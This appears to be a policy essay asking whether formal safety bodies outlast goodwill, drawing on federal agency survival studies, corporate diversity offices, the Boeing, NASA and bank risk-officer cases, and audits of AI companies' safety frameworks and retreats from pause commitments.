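Lewis thinks protected agencies last longer only partly because they are harder to close. Fixed terms and party limits barely make closure harder, yet agencies with them still tended to last longer. In his view, they lasted because Congress liked what they did. An agency that the president cannot easily steer tends to stay close to the wishes of the Congress that designed it, and those wishes change less often than the president does.

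Lewis had no measure of the agencies' policies, so he had to assume this part of the argument. If he is right, independence from the chief executive protects a safety team mainly when someone else with power, usually the board, wants its work to continue.

The figures may also overstate the benefit of independence. Congress probably gave the most protection to the agencies it cared about most, and those agencies might have lasted without it. Lewis's adjustments partly account for this but can't capture how strongly an agency's supporters felt. Regulatory agencies also had about a 48% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with about 25% for other agencies, whatever their design.

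Another problem with the budget result is that Lewis did not know when each agency's exemption from normal review began, so he marked an agency as exempt if it had ever been exempt. Some agencies gained their exemption after their creation, and an agency that survives for decades has more opportunities to gain one. The exempt group was also small and varied. Its 39 members included the passenger railway Amtrak and the Congressional Budget Office, which differ from an ordinary agency in much more than how they submit a budget.

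Written protections also depend on the courts. Lewis's data end in 1997, and American law has since moved in the president's favour. In *Seila Law* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not shield the sole director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from dismissal at will. In May 2025 it allowed President Trump to keep dismissed members of two federal boards out of office while they challenged their removal, although the statutes for both boards still permitted dismissal only for cause. A company's charter could similarly lose its force if nobody with standing to enforce it can persuade a court to do so.

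### The most dangerous years may come later

Anthony Downs expected an agency to be most vulnerable just after its creation and to become safer as it gained allies. Theories of deliberate agency design imply that an agency is safest at first and becomes more vulnerable later, because the coalition that created it is strongest at the start and then breaks up.

Carpenter and Lewis found a pattern that fits neither theory. An agency's risk of termination started fairly low, rose for several years and then declined. They attribute this to politicians learning about the agency over time. Politicians rarely get clear evidence about an agency, since scandals and large failures are uncommon. Closing one is costly and hard to undo, so they wait until they have seen enough evidence. An agency that has gone a long time without a serious failure looks reliable, so politicians leave it alone.

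The timing of the peak is unclear. It is given as five years in the article's abstract and 12 in its conclusion, and it falls somewhere in between in the main statistical models. In a simpler year-by-year analysis, the odds of termination were about twice as high in the fifth year as in the first. That difference was only just significant at the 10% level, and the later decline is better supported.

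If safety bodies at AI companies follow this pattern, their survival so far is weak evidence that they will last. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is two and a half years old, and most federal agencies also survived to that age. But AI companies change much faster than governments, so the dangerous period could come sooner. Their leaders also see the releases that a safety team delays but not the accidents it prevents, so a long record without disasters might convince a chief executive that the team was unnecessary.

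Carpenter and Lewis also found that the government closed fewer agencies when its budget deficit was large, although the relationship weakened when they accounted for how many new agencies it was creating. Closing an agency costs money in the short run because the government has to pay severance, win over the agency's supporters and find someone else to do the work. Teams at a company probably don't have the same protection, because the company can quickly dissolve a team of 20 and move its members and computing power to a product.

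### What happens to a plain pledge

The US government publishes a list of the agencies it has ended, but companies keep no such list of the committees they have closed. Researchers studying what lasts inside a company have therefore had to count other things.

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025, Nature Climate Change) tracked 1,041 companies that had set targets for cutting their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. About 60% met their targets, 9% failed, and the remaining 31% stopped reporting on them. Only three of the companies that failed received any media coverage for it, and the study found no significant stock market reaction. Announcing the targets, by contrast, had brought the companies better press and higher environmental scores.

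This gives a rough baseline for voluntary pledges with a number and a deadline. Six in ten is better than a cynic might expect, but companies choose their own targets and can choose easy ones. Many AI safety commitments would be harder to track because they have no deadline or agreed unit of measurement. The baseline also doesn't isolate the effect of goodwill, because some of these companies surely had sustainability departments working on the target, and the results don't separate them from companies that had only made an announcement.

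The quietly dropped targets are the most relevant part for AI. A company that drops a target this way faces almost no consequences, and outsiders notice only if they go back and check. A standing body required to report on the target each year would at least make the company's silence easier to notice.

### What an office adds

*Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) provides perhaps the best evidence on whether such a body changes what a company does. It examines efforts to bring more women and black employees into management at 708 private American workplaces between 1971 and 2002. That goal is far from AI safety, but it also competes with managers' more immediate targets.

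The researchers took the race and sex of managers from the staff reports that larger employers must file with the federal government each year. They combined these with a survey that asked human resources managers when each workplace had adopted any of seven diversity programmes. Three of the programmes created what the researchers call responsibility structures: a diversity committee, full-time diversity staff, or an affirmative action plan, which sets yearly goals and usually puts someone in charge of them. The other four were diversity training, evaluating managers on diversity, networking groups and mentoring.

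Employers who already cared about diversity might be more likely to set up a committee, so Kalev and colleagues used fixed effects for each workplace, which compare it with itself at other times. This removes any lasting difference between employers, such as a long-standing commitment to fairness. Fixed effects for each year removed changes that affected every workplace at once. The researchers also adjusted for factors that varied within a workplace, including its size, lawsuits, and the make-up of the local labour force.

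The table shows how the odds that a manager came from each group changed after a workplace adopted a programme. "No clear change" means the estimate was not statistically significant.

| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | No clear change | +4% |
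| Mentoring | No clear change | +24% | No clear change |
| Networking | +8% | No clear change | −9% |
| Diversity evaluations of managers | +6% | No clear change | −8% |
| Diversity training | No clear change | −7% | No clear change |

All three groups made gains only after employers set up committees or appointed full-time staff. Training comes closest to a programme for building goodwill, because it tries to change the attitudes of individual managers. It was followed by a decline for black women and no gains for the other two groups.

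These percentages are changes in a group's odds, meaning the share of managers who belong to the group divided by the share who don't. Kalev and colleagues give the example of an 8% fall in the odds for white men. If white men had been 70% of managers, their odds would drop from 2.33 to about 2.15, and their share would fall about two percentage points, to roughly 68%. Starting from 50%, their share would also fall about two points, to roughly 48%.

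For groups that hold few management jobs, the practical effect can be tiny. At the average workplace that set up a committee, black women's share of management rose from 1.4% to 1.8%. That is a relative increase of almost 30%, but it amounts to less than one additional black woman per 200 managers. White women's share rose from 23.0% to 26.2%, or about three additional women per 100 managers.

Responsibility structures also made some of the other programmes work better. Training was followed by gains for white women only at workplaces with such a structure. Where someone was responsible for the results, mentoring helped black women more and networking did less harm to black men. Each of these improvements was clear for only one of the three disadvantaged groups, so the pattern is suggestive but not uniform. If it carries over to AI, a company would get more from its model tests when a named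 person had to follow up the results.

### How far the diversity evidence goes

The comparison within workplaces does not rule out every alternative explanation. Suppose a new chief executive who cares about diversity sets up a committee in her first year and also starts promoting more women. Kalev and colleagues would then attribute some of the effect of her goodwill to the committee. They checked for changes that began two or three years before a programme, and repeated the analysis using only workplaces that eventually adopted it. The results held, which makes this problem less likely, but a leader who did both things in the same year could still bias the results.

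Outside pressure also contributed. All three groups saw increases after discrimination lawsuits, and white women and black men saw increases after federal compliance reviews. Holding a government contract, which brought a legal duty to take affirmative action, had no such benefit on its own. Employers seem to have responded when outsiders checked on them, whether or not they had a dedicated office of their own.

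The study's most important limitation for the question of lasting commitments is that it measures what programmes achieved while they existed, not how long they lasted. Its only evidence on survival is a remark that employers rarely discontinued a programme, which should be treated with some caution. The researchers asked managers in 2002 about events going back to 1971, and people may forget a committee that met for two years in the 1980s. The sample also included only workplaces that were still operating, and half of it came from establishments that had been filing federal reports since at least 1980.

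On average, workplaces that created such offices went on to appoint a somewhat different mix of managers, which counts against the view that these offices are usually disconnected from everyday work.

Evidence from banking is more closely related to safety. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of the strength and independence of risk management at large American bank holding companies. A bank scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was a senior executive with a salary close to the chief executive's, and its board risk committee was experienced and met often. Banks with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans, less exposure to extreme losses, and better profits and stock returns during the crisis. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with a lower risk of extreme losses in the next.

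The index measured the officer's standing, so a bank could employ a chief risk officer and still score badly. Pay is a reasonable proxy for whether colleagues have to listen. The weakness is again that cautious banks may both take fewer risks and appoint powerful risk officers. Bad loans also eventually appear in a bank's accounts and show whether the risk officer was right, an advantage that AI companies lack.

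### When outside support turns into opposition

The diversity offices that Kalev and colleagues studied developed under federal law that favoured their work, though enforcement varied. Much of that support reversed between 2023 and 2026. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1965 executive order behind federal contractors' affirmative action plans, and his administration began to treat many diversity programmes as possible discrimination. By May 2025 American employers had cut about 13% of diversity jobs. Sixty-one companies in the S&P 100, an index of very large American firms, dropped explicit diversity criteria for choosing directors.

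The 13% and 61% figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that jobs last longer than written policies. The 13% figure counts individual posts across many employers, and a company can cut half its diversity staff while keeping the office, or keep all of them under a new title. The 61% figure counts a particular sentence or rule about boards at 100 giant companies, which a company can easily delete.

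Neither figure is comparable with the results from 1971 to 2002, because Kalev and colleagues measured who became a manager, not how many diversity specialists a company employed. A useful comparison would need promotion data, rather than job and policy counts, to show whether companies with committees and full-time staff kept promoting women and black employees after 2023 while otherwise similar companies without them stopped.

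They do suggest a limit to what an office can withstand. Specialists kept their programmes going through the Reagan years by presenting them as good for business, but the government had mostly just stopped pressing employers for the work. After 2023, an employer could face legal trouble for continuing it, so the office that had once protected the company from lawsuits could now prompt one. Specialists could still rename the programme, but they could no longer argue that keeping it was the safe choice.

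Safety teams at AI companies also have influence partly because regulators and customers ask about testing. If a government lost interest in AI safety, these teams would lose one of their arguments. If it began to penalise companies for delaying or restricting their models, the teams' own lawyers might advise them to stop doing so.

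## Case studies from aviation, spaceflight and banking

Inquiries into disasters can show how people in a safety office behave when a launch or a sale is at stake, which counting the surviving offices does not reveal. Investigators can demand internal emails and question the people who were present. In each case below, a safety or risk office existed before the failure but had too little independence or standing to change the outcome.

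### Boeing: from approved engineers to a company-run unit

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new American airliner, but it has too few engineers to check every part. For more than 50 years it has let some manufacturers' employees do part of this work on its behalf. It used to appoint these engineers individually. The manufacturer paid many of them, but each had a regular contact at the FAA.

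In 2005 the FAA set up a different system, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which gives the authority to the company. Boeing received its authorisation in 2009. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an inquiry into two crashes that killed 346 people, describes how Boeing then chose and managed about 1,500 of these engineers with little FAA involvement. Boeing's managers and advisers stood between the engineers and the FAA's specialists, partly because the FAA wanted to field fewer questions.

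One engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that the older appointees knew they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would. "That check is no longer there," the engineer said. The old appointment gave engineers a professional reason to resist their managers, although it did not stop Boeing from dismissing them. It was also far from perfect, and in one case the FAA took more than three years to move from its first concerns about an appointee to refusing a renewal.

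The committee found signs of pressure under the new system. In a survey that Boeing ran in November 2016, 39% of the engineers who responded perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Meanwhile, the FAA increased the share of 737 MAX certification tasks it delegated to Boeing from 28 of 87 in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 24 engineers, and there were more than 60 Boeing representatives for each of them.

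Some of these representatives noticed problems with MCAS, the flight-control software that pushed both aircraft into a dive. In 2016 one of them questioned its ability to activate repeatedly. Boeing reviewed the concern, decided that MCAS broke no real requirement and made minor adjustments, but nobody told the FAA. Several representatives also knew that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, a condition the pilot found "catastrophic". They didn't tell the FAA either, because no rule specifically required them to.

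Boeing had a standing body, and at least some of its members cared enough to speak up, but they raised their concerns with colleagues who could explain them away. An AI company's testing team would be in much the same position if a government let the team certify the company's models but received its reports only through management.

Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the survey figures are Boeing's own, and a technical review that the FAA commissioned in 2019 also found signs of undue pressure and obstacles to contacting the FAA.

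### New protections, and what engineers said about them

Before the crashes, Congress had been pushing for more delegation. A law of 5 October 2018 required the FAA to "delegate fully" the functions in a company's approved manual unless an inspection or investigation showed a need for limits. The first 737 MAX crashed 24 days later. In December 2020 Congress deleted that requirement and added several protections, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*. The FAA must assign its own advisers to members of units like Boeing's, and a company may not prohibit members from contacting the FAA.

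Since January 2022 the FAA has also had to approve each new member, which partly restores the old system of personal appointment. Under the U.S. Code, it can withdraw its approval at any time, for any reason it considers appropriate. The member can appeal to the agency but not to a court, so the rule does more to make members answerable to the FAA than to protect their jobs.

A supervisor at an airliner manufacturer who interferes with a member's FAA work now risks a personal fine. The U.S. Code defines interference fairly narrowly, as "blatant or egregious" behaviour such as threats or harassment, or as other duties that conflict with that work. A disappointing pay rise would be hard to count as either. Members must report interference to an office inside the company, which investigates and sends the results to the FAA.

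The same law required an expert panel to examine whether Boeing's unit could make sound decisions. Its February 2024 report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, draws on more than 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA staff. The panel thought that separating the unit's management from Boeing's design engineers and business units had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but managers could still retaliate through pay and through the rankings that decide who goes on furlough. Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still answered to the old ones, despite the change "on paper".

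The panel asked Boeing for figures showing whether these reforms worked and received none. Employees in every kind of role doubted that the company's new safety management system would last. In August 2023 Boeing changed its safety policy from "we make safety our top priority" to "safety is our foundation", which is harder to hold anyone to. Product safety accounted for about 4% of the annual bonus award for 2022. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, so the panel may not have heard everything.

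### How much authority Boeing has regained

The FAA has used short renewals as leverage. In 2022 it extended Boeing's authorisation for three years instead of the five Boeing had requested, and required that unit members be able to work without management interference, according to Aviación al Día's *FAA Extends Program Allowing Boeing to Perform Certain Tasks* (2025). In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The FAA later accepted all 53 of the expert review panel's recommendations, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

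A memo from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) reported that Boeing staff still felt pressure to put speed ahead of quality. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) found that the FAA was still struggling to deal with allegations of undue pressure. According to the Anchorage Daily News' *FAA's failing system of monitoring Boeing blasted by federal watchdog* (2024), the FAA exceeded its minimum number of audits at 737 and 787 plants from 2021 to 2023, but the inspector general questioned whether those audits could establish that Boeing was following the rules.

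In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for another three years. Its criteria included policies against interfering with unit members and the unit's ability to complete projects independently, and the FAA saw improvement in "most areas", according to AirlineGeeks' *FAA Renews Program Allowing Boeing to Carry Out Agency Tasks* (2025).

Boeing still lacked the important power to issue final airworthiness certificates, which the FAA had taken over for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. The Senate Commerce Committee noted that the FAA had agreed to set specific, measurable criteria for returning delegated powers by the end of September 2025. That month the FAA announced that it and Boeing would issue certificates on alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) reported that eight months of data showed comparable production quality whoever issued the certificates, and Boeing resumed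 issuing all of them on 20 July 2026.

The alternating weeks are an unusually good comparison because the same factories built the aircraft throughout. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results. The trial also covered finished aircraft, so it did not test whether a unit member would now take a doubtful design to the FAA over a manager's objections, the safeguard that failed with MCAS.

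### NASA: an independent office on the programme's budget

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The night before, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets had argued against launching in such cold weather, and their managers overruled them. Nobody had invited NASA's safety staff to the discussion. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, recommended a safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator. It said the office should have authority over safety throughout the agency, enough staff, and independence from the programmes it checked.

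NASA created the office the same year, but safety staff at its centres still depended on programmes such as the shuttle for their funding. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits for Congress, recommended in the title of a report that NASA centralise this funding.

In January 2003 a piece of foam struck the shuttle Columbia 81.9 seconds into its flight. Managers decided that the strike did not threaten the mission, despite their engineers' concerns, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). While the shuttle was in orbit, they also turned down requests for images of the damage. Columbia broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts aboard.

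The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found only "the vestiges of a once robust systems safety program" at NASA, where it had expected a vigorous safety organisation very different from the one the Rogers Commission had described. The safety office at NASA headquarters had no direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff, and the shuttle programme paid for their work. The board concluded that the safety organisation lacked the independence, resources and authority to challenge the programme effectively.

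The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended giving NASA headquarters direct control of the shuttle's safety staff, with separate funding. It also recommended a new engineering authority, with no responsibility for cost or schedule, to decide on technical requirements and any exceptions to them. The Board predicted that its changes "will be internally resisted" and asked NASA to report to Congress on them every year.

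Warwick reported for FlightGlobal that the board also had "no confidence" that the shuttle could fly safely for more than a few years "based solely on renewed post-accident vigilance". This kind of goodwill grows after a disaster, but the board had already seen it fade once.

In 2003 NASA set up the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which is funded by headquarters and can run its own tests on problems in any programme. The center came up at a hearing on the Columbia accident that September (House Committee on Science, *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report*, 2003) and was still operating in 2025. NASA also gave senior engineering and safety officials a way to take disagreements to the administrator without going through the programme's managers.

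An early test came in 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until NASA had fixed another foam problem. The administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their objections but decided to launch, and Discovery landed safely. The officials could not veto the launch, but Griffin had to overrule them openly, whereas in 1986 the engineers' objections never reached the people who made the final decision.

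### Banks: who can remove the risk officer?

Paul Moore was head of regulatory risk at HBOS, a large British bank, until its chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed him in late 2004. Moore told Parliament's Treasury Committee in 2009 that he had warned the board that HBOS was growing too fast and that its sales culture was out of balance. He said the bank then appointed a sales manager with no background in risk management as its group risk director. HBOS disputed his account, and a review for the bank by the accounting firm KPMG did not support his allegations. Moore brought a whistleblowing claim and settled it for compensation, which, as with the Brussels data protection officer, would not have restored him to his post.

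HBOS agreed to a rescue takeover by Lloyds TSB in September 2008. In 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards found that the bank's risk function had low status and that successive risk directors lacked experience and hoped to advance elsewhere in the bank. A risk director who hopes to run a sales division next year has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even without any threat of dismissal. Keeping Moore might not have saved HBOS, though, because his warnings mainly concerned retail sales and the heaviest losses came from corporate lending.

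Later rules make it harder to remove a bank's chief risk officer. In 2009 the banker David Walker recommended, in a review for the British government, that removal should require the board's prior agreement. The EU put a similar requirement into Article 76(5) of its 2013 Capital Requirements Directive. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, added in 2015 that a bank should disclose the removal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor.

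A board that trusts its chief executive will probably approve the dismissal, so having to explain it to a supervisor may be the stronger protection. These rules also cover only the head of risk management, so they might not have covered Moore, whose post was narrower.

Requiring a company to have a safety or risk post does not ensure that the post stays filled. Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, had more than $200 billion in assets, and American rules required it to have a chief risk officer and a risk committee. Its chief risk officer stopped doing the job in April 2022, and no successor started until the end of December. The risk committee met 18 times that year, up from seven the year before. In March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion in a single day, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

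According to the Federal Reserve's review, published that April, the bank's own model showed that rising interest rates could cost it more than its limits allowed. The bank responded by changing the model's assumptions about how long customers would leave their deposits in place, which improved the results without reducing the risk. An experienced risk officer might have objected, but the vacancy cannot explain the whole failure, because the bank had bought many of the long-term bonds that caused its losses while it still had a risk officer. An AI company that copied the banks' rules would need a deadline for filling the post as well as a rule about dismissal.

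### What a collection of disasters leaves out

The table separates the parts of each commitment that lasted until the disaster.

| Case | Text | Body | Capacity | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's certification unit, 2009–2019 | Lasted | Lasted | Many staff, limited contact with the FAA | Checks continued, but important concerns stayed inside Boeing |
| NASA's safety office, 1986–2003 | Lasted | Lasted | Too few independent resources | Weakened |
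| HBOS's risk function, 2004–2008 | Lasted | Lasted | Low status and inexperienced directors | Weak |
| Silicon Valley Bank's risk function, 2022–2023 | Lasted | Committee lasted, chief's post empty for eight months | Reduced | Meetings continued while the bank adjusted its model |

These cases don't show that safety bodies usually fail, because inquiries follow accidents, not launches that a safety officer stopped in time. NASA flew 87 successful shuttle missions between the two accidents, and its safety staff may have prevented disasters on some of them. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, American airlines had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, on more than 10 million flights a year. Manufacturers were doing most of the certification work on their own aircraft by the end of that period.

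Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Engineers on a new airliner raise many questions, and after a crash investigators concentrate on the few that concerned its cause. If most of the others were about harmless issues, managers who dismissed the important ones may have been less reckless than they now appear.

The cases also cannot settle whether structures work better than goodwill, because all four organisations had both. Each organisation might have failed sooner without its safety office, but the inquiries had no way to test this. The House committee did not investigate other manufacturers with the same kind of authorisation, so its findings cannot show whether company-run units generally do worse than the individually appointed engineers they replaced.

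## Audits of AI companies' written commitments

Outsiders who audit AI companies usually have to compare what a company promised with what it has published since, unlike the investigators of Boeing and NASA. But their audits cover many companies at once, which allows a rough test of whether companies with more formal structure keep more of their promises. Overall, these companies appear to keep somewhat more of them, but the difference could be due to chance. Structure made no visible difference for the promise that would require the greatest sacrifice, which is to pause development when a model becomes too dangerous.

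### Promises to the White House

Sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024. They promised, for example, to test models before release and to protect model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy of a model. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and three colleagues split these promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point for each indicator that its public documents showed it had met by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole group discussed the rest.

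The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed the commitments only in July 2024.

Companies did best at marking AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92%. Many earned full marks automatically because they make no such models, but the eight that do still averaged 84%. Companies averaged 64% on public reporting, but only 35% on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. They did worst at protecting model weights, averaging 17% or 23%. The article gives both figures, apparently because it scores the software company Palantir in two ways.

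All 16 companies described what their models can do, which also helps to advertise the models. The low score for security is harder to interpret, since a company with strong defences may prefer not to describe them to potential thieves.

One indicator directly measured structure, based on the companies' promise to empower their trust and safety teams, which deal with misuse and other harms. To earn the point, a company had to name such a team and publish evidence that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Only Google and Inflection, a much smaller AI developer, did so. Wang and colleagues credited them with including the teams' assessments in the pre-launch process and authorising the teams to block malicious users. OpenAI and Anthropic both failed this indicator, although OpenAI had the highest overall score.

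Google and Inflection together met 55% of the other 29 indicators, the same share as the 14 companies that had not shown they empowered their teams. This comparison gives no sign that companies with empowered teams keep their commitments better, but two companies are far too few to establish much, especially when Google met 76% of those indicators and Inflection 34%.

### What safety frameworks say about governance

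*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers work with SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management. A quarter of the total score depends on governance, including who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the results.

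The median governance score was 20%. Anthropic scored highest with 49%, followed by G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, with 38% and OpenAI with 35%. Microsoft scored 25%, xAI 16%, Meta 15%, Google DeepMind 12% and Cohere 7%. SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, which is a reason for some caution about its second place.

Only Anthropic gave any detail about an executive responsible for its framework, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Methods for scoring higher were already known, since a company that copied the best governance provision from each of its peers would have scored 75%.

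Stelling and colleagues also scored risk culture, which is the closest these audits come to measuring staff goodwill. Eight companies scored 10% or less. The chipmaker NVIDIA scored 75% because its framework describes safety drills and making risk part of engineers' daily work. Anthropic and xAI scored 50%. xAI received its score for saying that it might survey employees about important future developments in AI, which is very weak evidence of whether its engineers would object to an unsafe release.

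Scores for protecting staff who speak up varied more. Anthropic and G42 each scored 90%. Both frameworks allow anonymous reports, and Anthropic's also commits the company to protecting whistleblowers from retaliation and giving them a route to the board if a complaint concerns the executive in charge. Microsoft and xAI scored 75%. OpenAI scored 25% because its framework mentions a whistleblowing policy but includes no promise not to retaliate. Most of the others scored 10% or less.

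A company's written protections may not reflect how it treats its critics. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which bars someone from criticising the company.

### How companies got around their own rules

The Midas Project keeps a public record of changes to AI companies' safety policies and of apparent violations. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several cases from that record. In most of them, the company had an explanation.

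xAI's framework of August 2025 barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. A week later the company released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it carries out tasks by itself, as coding models often do. This is the same company that earned 75% for protecting staff who speak up, which shows how little a good score for a document can reveal about conduct.

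In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as having "High" cybersecurity capability. Critics said this rating meant OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only if a model could also act autonomously for long periods. It acknowledged that it had no robust way to test for that ability. Steven Adler and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought the wording was clear.

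OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group might have settled a question about what the company's framework meant. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for the group, the highest score for any company's advisory committee. But OpenAI's leadership can decide without the group, and nobody outside the company could rule on the framework's meaning before the model's release.

Google's case depended on what counts as a new model. Its framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. In the same month, Google released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The company later said it had also done further safety tests. It launched Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the Deep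 Think release, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think users had probably been using that model all along.

Companies have also rewritten their commitments, sometimes removing references to specific oversight bodies. The second version of Google DeepMind's framework named three councils that could review its safety decisions. The third version, from September 2025, refers only to an "appropriate governance function". The councils may well still meet, but outsiders can no longer check whether the right one approved a release. Stelling and colleagues found no clear public justification for this change, or for xAI's decision to replace "would" with "may" in several of its commitments. In February 2026, by contrast, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and explained why at length.

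### The retreat from promises to pause

Anthropic was one of several companies that backed away from that promise. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation group METR, found conditions for halting development in eight of 12 companies' policies. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that four of those eight, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or removed their promises to pause unilaterally. Its panel of seven reviewers graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June.

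The reviewers found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks now let the companies adjust to what competitors do, and that Google DeepMind has in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. They also found that Meta had backtracked, but gave less detail.

The companies' main reason is competition. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while its competitors were "blazing ahead". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association to which all four companies belong, has argued that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if others proceed with weaker safeguards. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's framework, the company might lower its requirements if a competitor had already released an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own model would then add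 little further danger. Anthropic would then also press the US government to act.

This argument has some merit, because a company that pauses alone does not stop others from building the same system. But if every company measures its own risk against its competitors' models, then once one company lowers its standard, all the others can justify lowering theirs. The reviewers warned of a "race to the bottom" for this reason.

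By June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. All three made this conditional on other well-resourced companies, including Chinese ones, stopping at the same time under terms everyone could verify, and no company offered to go first.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns, so it is not a neutral observer. Mistral, a French company that received a failing grade, complained that the method penalises developers who publish their model weights. These objections matter more for the grades than for the finding that companies have retreated from commitments to pause, which readers can check by comparing successive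 versions of the frameworks.

### Did companies with more structure keep more promises?

Eight companies appear in both the White House study and the evaluation of safety frameworks. The table shows their governance scores beside their record on promises.

| Company | Governance score, 2025 | White House promises met by end of 2024 | Promise to halt development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 80% | Weakened |
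| OpenAI | 35% | 83% | Weakened |
| Microsoft | 25% | 73% | Made, not covered by the 2026 index |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 50% | Made, not covered by the 2026 index |
| Amazon | 21% | 67% | None listed |
| Meta | 15% | 67% | Weakened |
| Google | 12% | 77% | In effect removed |
| Cohere | 7% | 43% | None listed |

Companies with higher governance scores tended to meet more of their White House promises. The rank correlation is about 0.66, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly and 0 that they were unrelated. If there were no relationship, eight companies would still produce a correlation at least this far from zero between 5 and 10% of the time. The result also depends heavily on individual companies, falling to 0.49 without Cohere and rising to 0.85 without Google.

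Collecting more data would be difficult. A study would need about 30 companies to have a good chance of detecting a moderate correlation of 0.5, but only 12 had published a framework when Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks.

Another problem is that the governance scores come from 2025 documents, while the promises had to be met by the end of 2024, so a company might have kept its promises first and written better rules afterwards. Both scores also reward companies for publishing detailed documents, so a firm with a large policy staff could do well on each even if its committees had changed no decisions. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum in the White House study averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies, and the Forum publishes guidance on putting safety frameworks into practice.

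The auditors disagree about which companies have the most structure. One audit credited only Google, among these eight companies, with empowering its trust and safety team, while another gave Google's AI division the second-lowest governance score. Both judgements could be correct if the audits mean different things by "structure", since a team that blocks malicious users does different work from a committee that decides whether to release a model.

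The four companies that retreated from a promise to pause had governance scores ranging from 12%, the third lowest of all 12 companies, to 49%, the highest. Strong governance on paper evidently did not prevent a retreat. It is unknown whether it made one less likely, because the institute did not grade Microsoft, NVIDIA, G42 and Magic, the other four companies that had made such a promise. They would be an imperfect comparison anyway, because a company gives up less by promising to pause when it is not close to building the most capable models.

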